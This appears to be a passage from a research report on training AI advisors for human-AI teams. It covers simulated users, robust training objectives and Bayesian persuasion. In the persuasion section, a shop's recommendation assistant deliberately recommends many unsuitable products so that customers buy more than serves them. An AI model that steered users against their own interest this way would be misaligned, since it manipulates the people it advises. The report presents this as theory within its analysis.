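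Health apps offer the nearest parallel. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Armento, 2026) presents a large randomized trial of an assistant that adapts to its users. Buçinca and colleagues explain that systems in this field typically choose when to send people motivational messages. Such trials can test personalization outside the laboratory, but they involve no joint decision that researchers can score as right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about team-trained advisors.

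The three decision experiments differ from routine use in ways that could matter. Their online participants made a few dozen decisions at most, on tasks that require no professional training. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that they tested no experts and assumed that people do not change as they work with the AI. A team-trained advisor may be especially sensitive to such change, because it makes its mistakes on cases where people are confident and can easily see them. A worker who repeatedly sees the advisor mislabel a garbage truck may stop trusting it on dog breeds too, where its advice is most useful. Eighteen images are too few to show whether that happens.

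## Language-model assistants trained on simulated users

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice in conversation. A user asks, reads the answer, asks again, and eventually uses the result or gives up. Developers can train an assistant for such conversations by reinforcement learning, but that takes more conversations than they can easily collect from people, so they often rely on a user simulator, usually a second language model that writes the user's messages.

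When an assistant is trained on simulated users, the simulator is the human behavior model, and like a formula, it can be wrong about people. Its errors are harder to find, because a developer can look up and change the acceptance threshold in the formula of Bansal and colleagues but can't inspect a language model to see how often its simulated user accepts a wrong answer. Researchers have to compare the simulator with real people, or train assistants on different simulators and see which assistants people find more useful.

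### A simulated listener that accepts or rejects

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an early example that models acceptance directly, trains language models to express confidence in a way that helps people decide whether to believe them. Written answers convey confidence through explicit phrases such as "I'm not sure" and through tone and detail, such as an invented memory of seeing a film in the theater.

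The researchers had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second language model, the listener, estimated the probability that someone who didn't know the answer would accept each response. They removed the answer from the text so that the listener would judge only the wording. A probability above the median of 0.66 counted as acceptance. They then paired responses to the same question and trained Mistral-7B to favor the better one in each pair.

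The table compares their ranking of outcomes with team utility in Bansal and colleagues' model (a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1).

| Answer | Listener's decision | Rank in LACIE | Team utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Best (tied) | 1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Best (tied) | 0.5 |
| Correct | Rejects | Middle | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst | −1 |

Both measures score accepting a wrong answer as the worst outcome. But LACIE gives full credit for a wrong answer that the listener rejects, even though the user then has to find the right answer alone. Its ranking rewards honest signals of confidence but does not count the user's effort. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may not match what users value in a real team.

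Five people tested the result by accepting or rejecting the original and trained models' answers to 100 trivia questions. The counts exclude questions whose answers the participants already knew. Participants accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers but only 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted 31 of 37 correct answers from the original model and 30 of 37 from the trained one. The share of right decisions rose from 52% to 69%.

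With the simulated listener, this improvement came with a drop in the share of correct answers accepted, from 76% to 55%, partly because the trained model declined to answer a quarter of the questions. With people, the share hardly fell. The user model's overestimate of the drop was harmless, and its assumption that people trust confident wording was correct. However, the test was small, with only five people playing a trivia game, and they could only accept or reject answers.

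Later simulators write the user's side of a whole conversation. CollabLLM, a 2025 method, simulates how a conversation would continue after a response and bases the response's reward on that continuation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that research on training assistants this way has consistently used general-purpose chat models prompted to role-play as users.

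### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Developers train chat models to be helpful and articulate, but many customers are not. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The benchmark normally uses a language model as the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer on 165 tasks, with the same agent and instructions. Three groups of people covered all the tasks, so the researchers could compare people with each other as well as with 31 simulators.

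Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each between 0 and 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + 100 · (1 − MAE)] / 6.

D1 to D4 compare behavior: communication style, the amount of information per message, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several features. If a feature has the rate M in the simulator's messages and H in people's, its score is

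200 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gives a score of about 7. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users across five groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. MAE is the average gap between the simulator's and people's ratings of the same conversation.

One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. These are some of the differences behind the scores:

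| Feature | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

When something went wrong, people complained and accused the agent, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

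Simulated users were also easier to please. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 in detail because its ratings matched people's about as closely as the average simulator's did. On scales of three to five options, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic score, which checks the final state of a database, could not replace people's judgment either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

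Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's rank on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, did not reliably predict how well it simulated users, as measured by the index. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5, and its much larger successor Qwen3-235B scored 71.1. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

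The index has weaknesses as a measure of user models. The human customers were role-playing too, and someone pretending to want a refund has less at stake than someone who needs the money. The score for error reactions counts certain words and phrases in all messages, including those that don't follow a mistake. None of the six scores measures whether the user believed a false statement by the agent.

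### Assistants trained on different simulators

A simulator that doesn't sound like people can still be good enough for training. Suh and colleagues tested this by training several assistants that differed only in the simulator, a comparison the experiments with people in the previous section lacked. The best possible assistant for a given group of people doesn't depend on the simulator, so the difference between two assistants' results equals the difference in their regret, even though nobody knows how well the best assistant would do.

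All the assistants started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The four user simulators came from a larger model of the same family. The first role-played a user from a plain prompt. The second did the same but began each conversation with a real user's first message, and the third also received a random personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was trained on users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Two other language models scored each simulated conversation, and the score was the reward.

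Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the response. They then had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least five rounds. In each round, participants saw responses from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. A win rate of 50% means no difference between the two assistants.

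| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the original assistant, WildBench | Wins against the original assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play with personality traits | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

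Training on the plain role-play simulator produced no measurable improvement with people. The 95% confidence interval for the resulting assistant's win rate runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, which includes 50%. People preferred the assistant trained on the simulator built from real messages over the one trained on role-play in 57.3% of choices (interval 53.4% to 61.1%), a reliable but modest advantage.

Suh and colleagues also ran a crossed test like those in the earlier section on simulations. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last row gives results with a simulator trained on WildChat conversations from a different period.

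| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained on plain role-play | Trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Real messages, other period | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on real messages did as well with role-playing users as the assistant trained on those users, so training for difficult users did not reduce performance with easy ones. For the classifiers earlier in the report, by contrast, training for one kind of user reduced accuracy for another. A likely reason for the difference is that realistic conversations include cooperative users as well as vague and impatient ones.

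The crossed test ranked the assistants correctly but overstated the benefit of role-play training. In the last row, the role-play assistant scored 12 points above the original with the unfamiliar simulator, but people saw no difference between the two. The language models that scored this test had also supplied the reward in training, so some of the 12 points may reflect their preferences rather than users'.

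Larger simulators produced better assistants if they had learned from real users, but larger role-playing models brought no significant improvement. With simulators trained on real messages, the assistant's win rate against the original assistant on WildBench was 67.9% for a simulator with 7 billion parameters, 68.4% for 14 billion and 75.0% for 32 billion.

This seems to conflict with the User-Sim Index, on which the four models specially trained to imitate people or simulate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was also trained on users' messages from WildChat. However, a τ-bench customer has to stick to a detailed goal, and UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues gave their simulators only a general intent, so their result supports training a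 simulator on conversations like those the assistant will have. They leave goal-directed settings such as τ-bench to future work.

The study's relevance to advice is limited because the assistants were tiny by 2026 standards and people worked on tasks with no right answer. On WildBench, the advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not significant in math or coding, where the checklists depend mostly on a correct solution. The study shows that a better user model produces responses that people prefer, but not that those responses help people make better decisions.

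### Simulated users with knowledge and opinions

Two later papers add things to the simulator that a user's messages don't show directly.

*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a model of what the user understands. Its simulator represents a topic as a network of concepts, some of which are prerequisites for others. The simulated user has one of four levels of understanding for each concept. A good explanation raises the level by one step, but only as far as the user's understanding of the prerequisites allows. Too many unfamiliar concepts in one turn reduce the gain, so a long answer that helps a doctor can overwhelm a patient.

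One study compared a user simulator with 705 conversations in which people of different knowledge levels worked on math problems or expert questions with different assistants. It tested whether the simulator and the people agreed on which of two assistants did better, counting only pairs with a clear difference in the human results. The simulator agreed in 27 of 37 comparisons on math and 26 of 35 on expert questions, where guessing would be right half the time. It did best for novices, agreeing in 23 of 25 comparisons, and no better than chance for people with intermediate knowledge of math.

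KnowSim did only slightly better than the best ordinary role-playing simulator at judging the overall quality of an interaction, the one measure both can produce. It agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons, and the role-playing simulator agreed in 16. KnowSim's advantage is that it can show why an assistant fails. Among nine language models, DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most but overloaded them more than almost any other model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best overall for advanced users. A developer who is wrong about users' knowledge level may therefore choose the wrong assistant.

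Lee and colleagues have used KnowSim only to evaluate assistants, not to train them. Its simulated users never forget anything during a conversation and don't become bored or frustrated. How much they learn depends on labels for how fully the assistant explained a concept. No label marks an explanation as wrong, so a simulated novice would apparently learn as much from a fluent but incorrect explanation as from a correct one.

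*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) adds the user's opinion of each response to the simulation. Before writing the next message, the simulator produces a private evaluation that includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a reaction (criticism, praise or neither). The evaluation is useful because dissatisfied users often rephrase a request without saying what was wrong. The ratings can serve as the reward when training an assistant. Naous and colleagues report that this worked about as well as using separate language models as judges and took less than half the computation.

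However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, inferred the private evaluations in the training data from WildChat conversations, so they are not users' own. On held-out conversations, the simulators' ratings correlated with these inferred ratings at 0.39 to 0.45, somewhat more strongly than those of role-playing models of the same size. Naous and colleagues also report a closer match with real users' ratings. The simulators wrote more realistic messages than role-playing models, but they were not always better at criticizing the assistant when real users did. At the largest size, the role-playing model scored 72.4 on this measure and the new simulator scored 69.9. Naous and colleagues explain that the added thoughts can make a simulator more hesitant to criticize.

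Making simulated users more realistic can also make them less useful as a source of reward. The researchers restricted the simulated users' private thoughts to things that real users can observe, such as formatting or whether the assistant followed every instruction. This is realistic because users often cannot tell that an answer is wrong. But team utility depends on whether the final decision is right, and training an assistant on what users notice does little to discourage mistakes they would miss.

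### An evaluation in which people and model users agreed

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real users and found little difference. Their paper, *InteractiveWorld*, presents a simulated environment for assistants in wearable devices such as smart glasses. The assistant receives images of what the wearer sees and gives spoken-style instructions, for example on how to clean up a laboratory. Another language model plays the wearer and turns the instructions into actions. The environment checks whether the objects ended up in the right places.

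On 36 of the tasks, the researchers replaced the model user with each of three people in turn. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with the model user from their main tests and with the people.

| Assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro as the user | Average of three people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 42.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 21.3% |

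With the best assistant, the model user's outcome matched each person's on 84.3% of tasks on average, and the people's outcomes matched each other's on 85.2%. Wang and colleagues call this preliminary support for using model users and note that it is not a statistical test of equivalence. With 36 tasks, a completion rate near 40% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

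The result is compatible with the larger studies because it concerns a narrower kind of behavior. The prompt told the model users to carry out the assistant's guidance, and the people took the same role, so both had little reason to question the advice. The model user completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without help. The assistants' own weaknesses also caused most failures. Depending on the assistant, between 70% and 86% of first errors came from misreading the scene or losing track of what had happened, which a different user can do little about.

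Wang and colleagues also tested assistants that had not been trained on their simulator. Training is a harder test of a user model because it rewards any behavior that scores well with the simulator, even if it works only there. Suh and colleagues' role-play assistant gained 20 points with the simulator it had trained on but showed no measurable gain with people. Wang and colleagues plan to train assistants in their environment, but simulated users that match people before training may not match them afterward.

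### What simulated conversations leave out

Simulated users accept wrong answers more readily than real customers, who complain. They more often try another approach and give a good rating anyway, so the assistant is penalized less for mistakes than it would be if it trained with people. Simulators also tend to supply all the relevant details at once, so the assistant rarely has to ask for them in training. When a real user describes only half the problem, it may confidently answer the wrong question.

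Verification is harder to simulate because much of it happens outside the conversation. A user may open a source, call the airline or ask a colleague, and the chat log contains only the next message, if there is one. In the WildChat data that Naous and colleagues labeled, about 85% of users' reactions were neutral. Someone who checked the answer and found it correct may write the same neutral follow-up as someone who accepted a mistake. The checks that do leave a trace are mostly those that fail, as when a user pastes in an error message from the assistant's code. Training a simulator on more of these conversations would make its messages more realistic but wouldn't teach it when people check.

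The earlier payoffs show how large the loss could be. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a rational user accepts its answers, because accepting is worth 0.6 and checking is worth only 0.5. If the assistant adds a link to a good source, the effort of checking might fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the user would then check every answer and get 0.9.

A simulated user who never opens links gets 0.6 whether or not the response includes one. If the link makes the response even slightly longer to read, training will remove it. Real users who would have checked the link then lose 0.3 per question, and this loss would not appear in the simulated conversations or the simulator's ratings.

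## Training objectives that guard against uncertain user behavior

Formulas and language models both mispredict how real users behave, and a developer often cannot tell in advance in which direction the errors will go. To account for this uncertainty in training, the developer can replace the single assumed user with a set of user types and look for an advisor that performs acceptably with all of them. Different reasonable definitions of "acceptable" can lead to different advisors.

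Advisors S and T from the theory section are enough to compare the objectives. S is right on 85% of every kind of case, and T is right on 98% of one half of the cases and 60% of the other. The table covers a user who follows the 75% confidence threshold, as the developer assumes, and one who accepts all advice. With only two advisors, an advisor's regret for each user is its gap to the better of the two.

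| User | Team utility with S | Team utility with T | Regret with S | Regret with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the threshold | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.12 |

### Four objectives

V(A, u) is again the team utility of advisor A with user type u, and π(u) is the share of users of that type. V*(u) is the highest team utility any available advisor reaches with type u.

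- Average over a prior: settle on one estimate π₀ of the shares and maximize Σ π₀(u) V(A, u).
- Worst case: maximize min over u of V(A, u).
- Minimax regret: minimize max over u of [V*(u) − V(A, u)].
- Distributionally robust optimization (DRO): maximize min over π in P of Σ π(u) V(A, u), where the ambiguity set P contains every mix of users that the developer considers plausible.

The most common choice is to average over possible user behaviors. Mahmood and colleagues do this by giving training cases the weight 1 − F(C), which averages over a distribution of acceptance thresholds. Amin and colleagues extend the idea to a pair of models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to help where they are not. Each case has weight F(C) for the first model and 1 − F(C) for the second.

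If a share w of users accepts everything, T averages 0.73 − 0.15w, so the earlier break-even point of 0.2 also applies to w. At an estimated share of 10%, T averages 0.715, compared with 0.70 for the alternative, even though one user in ten does 0.12 worse with T.

The worst-case objective ignores the shares and selects S, whose lowest result is 0.70, compared with 0.58 for T. Minimax regret also selects S here, because S's maximum regret is 0.03 and T's is 0.12.

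The developer can reduce the largest expected regret a little further by giving T to a random 20% of users and S to the rest. A threshold follower then loses 0.03 with probability 0.8, and a user who accepts everything loses 0.12 with probability 0.2, so each has an expected loss of 0.024. However, users who accept everything and receive T still lose 0.12 each. Randomizing does not improve the worst-case objective, because any chance of receiving T lowers the expected result of users who accept everything.

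### How far the mix may differ from the estimate

Optimizing the average relies entirely on one estimate of the mix of users, while optimizing the worst case ignores that estimate. DRO lies between the two. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They explain that it is appealing because optimizing for one estimated distribution is sensitive to errors in that estimate, and guarding equally against everything that could happen is often too cautious.

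One common ambiguity set contains every mix of user types within some distance of the estimated mix. A simple distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in the types' shares. With two types, this is the absolute error in w. For example, if the developer estimates that 10% of users accept everything, a mix's distance from the estimate is how far its share of those users is from 10%.

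| Possible error in the estimate | Range of w | Worst result of T | DRO choice | Largest regret of T | Largest regret of S | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% to 15% | 0.7075 | T | 0 | 0.0225 | T |
| 0.15 | 0 to 25% | 0.6925 | S | 0.0075 | 0.03 | T |
| 0.35 | 0 to 45% | 0.6625 | S | 0.0375 | 0.03 | S |

In this table, regret is the gap to the better advisor for each mix. DRO selects T only if the estimate can be off by at most 0.10, while minimax regret over the same mixes selects T for possible errors up to 0.30. In the middle row, DRO gives up a possible gain of 0.03 to avoid a possible loss of 0.0075. A developer who weighs missed gains and losses equally should prefer minimax regret.

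The size of the set can be estimated from data. If 5 of 50 observed users accept everything, the standard error of the 10% estimate is about 4 percentage points, and two standard errors put the upper end of the range at 18.5%. DRO still selects T in this case. If the estimate rests on 2 of 20 users, the upper end is 23% and DRO selects S. The count is informative only if the observed users received low-confidence advice, which S never gives.

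Another ambiguity set protects the worst-off fraction α of users. It contains every mix in which no type's share exceeds π₀(u)/α, and the lowest average over this set equals the average result for that fraction. For example, let α be one half and let 10% of users accept everything. With T, all of those users belong to the worst-off half and make up 20% of it, so that half averages 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.70, exactly what S gives everyone. For any smaller fraction, S does better. Kuhn and colleagues point out that coherent risk measures, a broad class from finance, can also be written as an expected value under the worst distribution in some set.

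A third kind of set fixes only certain averages, such as the mean, and allows any distribution that matches them. Kuhn and colleagues warn that very different distributions can share the same averages, so such sets can include implausible ones. This is harmless for T in one respect, because T's result falls linearly as users accept more of its low-confidence advice unchecked. The result is the same whether 10% of users accept all of that advice or all users accept 10% of it.

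If the set contains every possible mix, DRO turns into the worst-case objective. A weighted average is never lower than its smallest term, so

Σ π(u) V(A, u) ≥ min over u of V(A, u),

and the two sides are equal when all the weight falls on the type with the lowest result. No mixture is worse for an advisor than its single worst type. The same holds for regret. One advisor shared by a whole mix cannot do better than the best advisor for each type separately, so an advisor's regret on a mix is at most the weighted average of its regrets with the types. A developer who wants protection against all mixtures therefore has to check only the types.

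### Two users who distort the worst case

A worst-case objective cannot help a developer choose among harmless advisors if the possible users include people who ignore all advice, because those advisors all tie for the highest score. Such people exist, so including them seems prudent, but they earn 0.50 with any advisor. S and T therefore both score 0.50, as does an advisor that is right on only 75% of all cases. The adherence model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet has the same weakness. If the adherence level can be as low as zero, the worst-case return is what the user would earn from habit alone, unless the advice is harmful.

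Minimax regret avoids this problem because every advisor's regret is zero with a user who never listens. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) also avoids it if the ambiguity set limits the share of such users.

The same problem arises outside human-AI teams. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) compares DRO, which minimizes worst-case loss, with minimax regret for ordinary prediction. In one example, a model serves two groups, one with fully predictable outcomes and one with noisy outcomes. DRO concentrates on the noisy group, where losses are high whatever the model does. The largest regret is 0.21 for the DRO solution and 0.03 for the minimax-regret solution. The paper also describes a scenario in which the solution with the lower worst-case loss is arguably the better choice.

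Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, found when the choice between distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and minimax regret matters in linear regression. If the real distribution differs only slightly from the observed one, DRO and many simpler methods have about the lowest possible regret. For larger differences, DRO's regret can exceed the lowest possible by a factor that grows with the number of variables, while minimax regret still achieves the best possible rate.

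Users who accept everything dominate the objective instead of flattening it. If the advisor's stated confidence is honest, these users differ from threshold followers only on cases below 75% confidence. On those cases, a threshold follower gets 0.50 by solving the case alone, while a user who accepts everything takes advice worth less than that. The user who accepts everything therefore has the worse result with any honest advisor. That result is twice the advisor's accuracy minus one, so maximizing the worst case means maximizing accuracy, and the developer is again training the advisor for its own performance rather than the team's.

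A third advisor, M, is right on 97.5% of one half of the cases and 72% of the other, for an overall accuracy of 84.75%. It earns 0.725 with threshold followers and 0.695 with users who accept everything. The worst-case objective rejects M in favor of S because M earns 0.005 less with users who accept everything, although it earns 0.025 more with threshold followers. Minimax regret clearly favors M, whose regret is 0.005 with both types of user.

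### Users missing from the set

So far S has been the cautious choice, but that depends on which users the developer considered. A demanding user might accept advice only at 90% confidence or more, even though the effort of solving a case still subtracts 0.5 from what they earn. With S, whose stated confidence never exceeds 85%, this user solves every case and earns 0.50. With T, they accept the advice given at 98% confidence, solve the rest, and earn 0.73.

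| Users in the set | Lowest result, S | Lowest result, T | Largest regret, S | Largest regret, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold followers, accept everything | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| The same plus demanding users | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Adding one plausible type reverses both robust choices. The result with the original two types was a guarantee for those two types only.

Some ambiguity sets cannot account for user types missing from the developer's sample. The worst-off-fraction set multiplies estimated shares by at most 1/α, so a share of zero stays zero. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence have the same limit in their usual form. If nobody in the sample demanded 90% confidence, training gives such users no weight, however large the set is.

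Wasserstein distances, which Kuhn and colleagues also review, measure how far users must move to turn one distribution into another, so users may end up at thresholds that nobody in the sample had. Suppose the estimate puts every user at a threshold of 75%, and the set allows an average shift of ε. The most efficient way to lower S's result is to move some users just above 85%, a shift of 0.10 that reduces S's result with them by 0.20. Lowering T's result requires moving users down to 60%, a shift of 0.15 that reduces it by 0.15, or above 98%, a shift of 0.23 that reduces it by 0.23. In the worst case, S earns 0.70 − 2ε and T earns 0.73 − ε until the losses reach their limits. With an average shift of 0.05, S earns 0.60 and T earns 0.68.

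T is the robust advisor under this set because its confidence levels lie further from the threshold than S's. S is the robust advisor under total variation with the two original types once the estimate may be off by more than 0.10. Both sets are valid, but they describe different errors in the assumed user behavior. The first covers people whose standards for accepting advice vary a little, and the second covers a few people who have stopped reading the confidence at all. A developer has to observe users, rather than rely on optimization, to decide which error is more likely.

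### Training by reweighting

The developer can compute every objective by hand when there are only two finished advisors to compare. But a classifier has thousands of adjustable parameters, so the developer has to optimize it while the user type with the worst results keeps changing. The usual method for the worst-case objective alternates between two updates.

1. Write down the team-utility formula of each user type. Give all types equal weight π(u) and start from an advisor already trained for accuracy.
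2. Run the current advisor on a batch of training cases. For each type, compute the loss L(u), which is minus the average team utility.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(ηL(u)), where η sets the speed, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Types that are doing badly gain weight.
4. Adjust the advisor slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss Σ π(u)L(u).
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the largest loss over the types no longer falls.

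For DRO, the developer adds a correction after step 3 that moves the weights back into the ambiguity set, for instance by capping the share of users who accept everything at 25%. For minimax regret, the developer first trains a separate advisor for each type and subtracts that advisor's loss from L(u). *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes the subtraction as Agarwal and Zhang's simple modification of an earlier DRO method by Sagawa and colleagues.

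The regret version behaves unexpectedly with S and T. The weight on users who accept everything, w, starts at 0.5, and η is 10. To keep the example short, step 4 jumps to whichever advisor is better at the current weights instead of adjusting gradually. The better advisor is T when w is below 0.2 and S otherwise.

| Round | Advisor | Weight on users who accept everything, after the round |
|---|---|---|
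| 1 to 5 | S | Falls from 0.50 to 0.18 |
| 6 | T | Rises to 0.43 |
| 7 to 10 | S | Falls to 0.18 |
| 11 | T | Rises to 0.43 |

The process keeps switching between S and T, because each round with S moves weight toward threshold followers, who do better with T, and one round with T moves it all back. In the long run, the process produces T in one round out of five, the share that minimizes the largest expected regret. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of advisors, so the developer has to save them and assign them to users at random. Stopping after round 6 and deploying the latest advisor would give everyone T, with a regret of 0.12. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the latest advisor can still be much worse than the average over the run, so the developer needs to test it against every user type before deploying it.

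The amount of computation depends on how the developer represents the users. Types defined by a formula can share the same predictions, so an extra type adds almost no computation. If a language model plays the users, each type needs its own conversations, so ten types need roughly ten times as many as one. Minimax regret also requires a complete training run for each type. If one of those runs ends in a poor solution, as happened to the neural network that Bansal and colleagues trained on German credit data, the developer underestimates the best performance possible for that type. The type's regret then looks too small, and training gives it too little weight.

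Robust training also performs worse when users do behave as assumed. Choosing S lowers performance by 0.03 with every threshold follower. The weights also depend on the measured loss, so a user type that looks bad by chance in a small sample gets training effort that another type needed more.

Giving even a small weight to users who accept everything has an unplanned benefit. With these users, the advisor's predictions affect the loss in every case, so training has a nonzero gradient where Bansal and colleagues' loss is flat.

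### Persuading people who choose imperfectly

Most proofs about advice for users of unknown rationality come from Bayesian persuasion, a theory in economics. In this theory, a sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't and commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each case. The receiver knows the rule and decides whether to act. Unlike a team-trained advisor, the sender never loses when the receiver acts, even if acting is bad for the receiver.

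Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, replaced the rational receiver with one who follows quantal response. If the receiver expects to be better off by x when not acting, the probability of acting is

1/(1 + exp(κx)).

The parameter κ is the receiver's rationality level. At κ = 0 the receiver chooses between the two options with equal probability, and as κ grows the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1.

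For example, suppose a shop's assistant recommends products to a customer, and the shop wants to sell as many as possible. One third of the products suit the customer, who gains 1 from buying a suitable product and loses 1 from buying an unsuitable one. If the customer is perfectly rational, the shop's best rule is to recommend all the suitable products and half of the unsuitable ones. Half of the recommended products are then suitable, so the customer is just willing to buy, and the shop sells two thirds of its products.

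If the customer instead has a rationality level of κ = 20, they buy only half the time when exactly indifferent, so sales drop to one third. The best rule for this customer recommends about 36% of the unsuitable products. Its recommendations are right 58% of the time, the customer follows 96% of them, and sales rise to 55%. Feng and colleagues prove that, in general, the less rational the receiver is, the more information the best rule reveals.

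They also prove that if the sender's gain from a sale is the same in every case, the rational-user rule earns at least half of what the best rule would, whatever κ is. This bound cannot be improved for that rule. In the example, the rule earns 60% of the best rule's earnings. A sender who doesn't know how rational the receiver is can therefore design for a rational one and still have this guarantee.

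How much of the best achievable result an assistant can guarantee with less rational customers depends on what it tells them about the products it doesn't recommend. Suppose there are several grades of unsuitable products. The assistant can state the grade of each one, which Feng and colleagues call censorship, or say only "not recommended", which they call a direct scheme. A rational customer buys none of these products either way, so both rules work equally well. A less rational customer sometimes buys a slightly unsuitable product, so knowing the grade can affect what they buy. With such customers, the direct scheme designed for a rational customer guarantees no fraction of the best achievable result.

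When the sender gains more from some cases than from others, both kinds of rule can fall short of the best one by a factor that grows with the number of possible states, even if the sender knows κ. If the sender doesn't know κ in this setting, no rule guarantees any fixed fraction of the best result, even with two states. But if there are two states and the sender knows κ up to a factor K, there is a rule whose shortfall grows only in proportion to K, provided κ is not too small.

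The impossibility result is less serious for a developer who measures regret. Feng and colleagues measure performance as a ratio, which can be unbounded even when the possible loss is tiny. In the example behind the result, the receiver is better off not acting in either state, so the sender gains only when the receiver acts by mistake. That gain is at most 0.5/(1 + exp(κ)), or about 0.003 at κ = 5. A bad rule might earn a tiny fraction of what the best rule earns, but the difference between them is at most about 0.003.

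They also cite a 2021 result by Babichenko and colleagues that does concern regret. If the sender knows nothing about the receiver's goals, there is no useful bound on the loss, even when the sender's gain is the same in every case. Uncertainty about how reliably someone chooses is therefore much easier to handle than uncertainty about what they want, which fits the earlier example of the building assistant that misread a habit as a goal.

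If an advisor pushes its recommendations to the exact limit of what a rational user would accept, a slightly noisy user will reject half of them. Leaving a small margin below that limit avoids most of the loss, and a developer can do this without knowing κ exactly.

### Learning the set from people's decisions

A developer can also let past decisions determine how large the set should be. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) does this for problems such as choosing a route. It assumes that people pick the best option according to their own, somewhat wrong, idea of the costs. For example, a driver may believe that a certain road is always jammed. Inverse optimization estimates the costs that would explain people's choices, and the system then recommends the best option under those estimates.

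Lin and colleagues show how badly a single estimate can fail. Suppose one unit of B or 100 units of A will meet a need, and a unit of A costs the same as a unit of B. Nearly everyone buys one unit of B, but about 0.6% of people believe that A is almost free and buy 100 units. The standard method chooses the costs that make all the choices look as sensible as possible, which requires pricing 100 units of A the same as one unit of B. Under these costs, every combination of the two looks equally good, so the system recommends one at random, and on average people buy 50 units of A they don't need. The loss grows without limit as the numbers in the example grow.

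Their method adds a safety margin in four steps. It

1. splits the recorded decisions into two parts and estimates the costs from the first part;
2. finds, for each decision in the second part, the costs closest to that estimate that would make the decision optimal;
3. draws a set around the estimate just large enough to include such costs for a chosen share γ of those decisions;
4. recommends the option with the lowest worst-case cost over the set.

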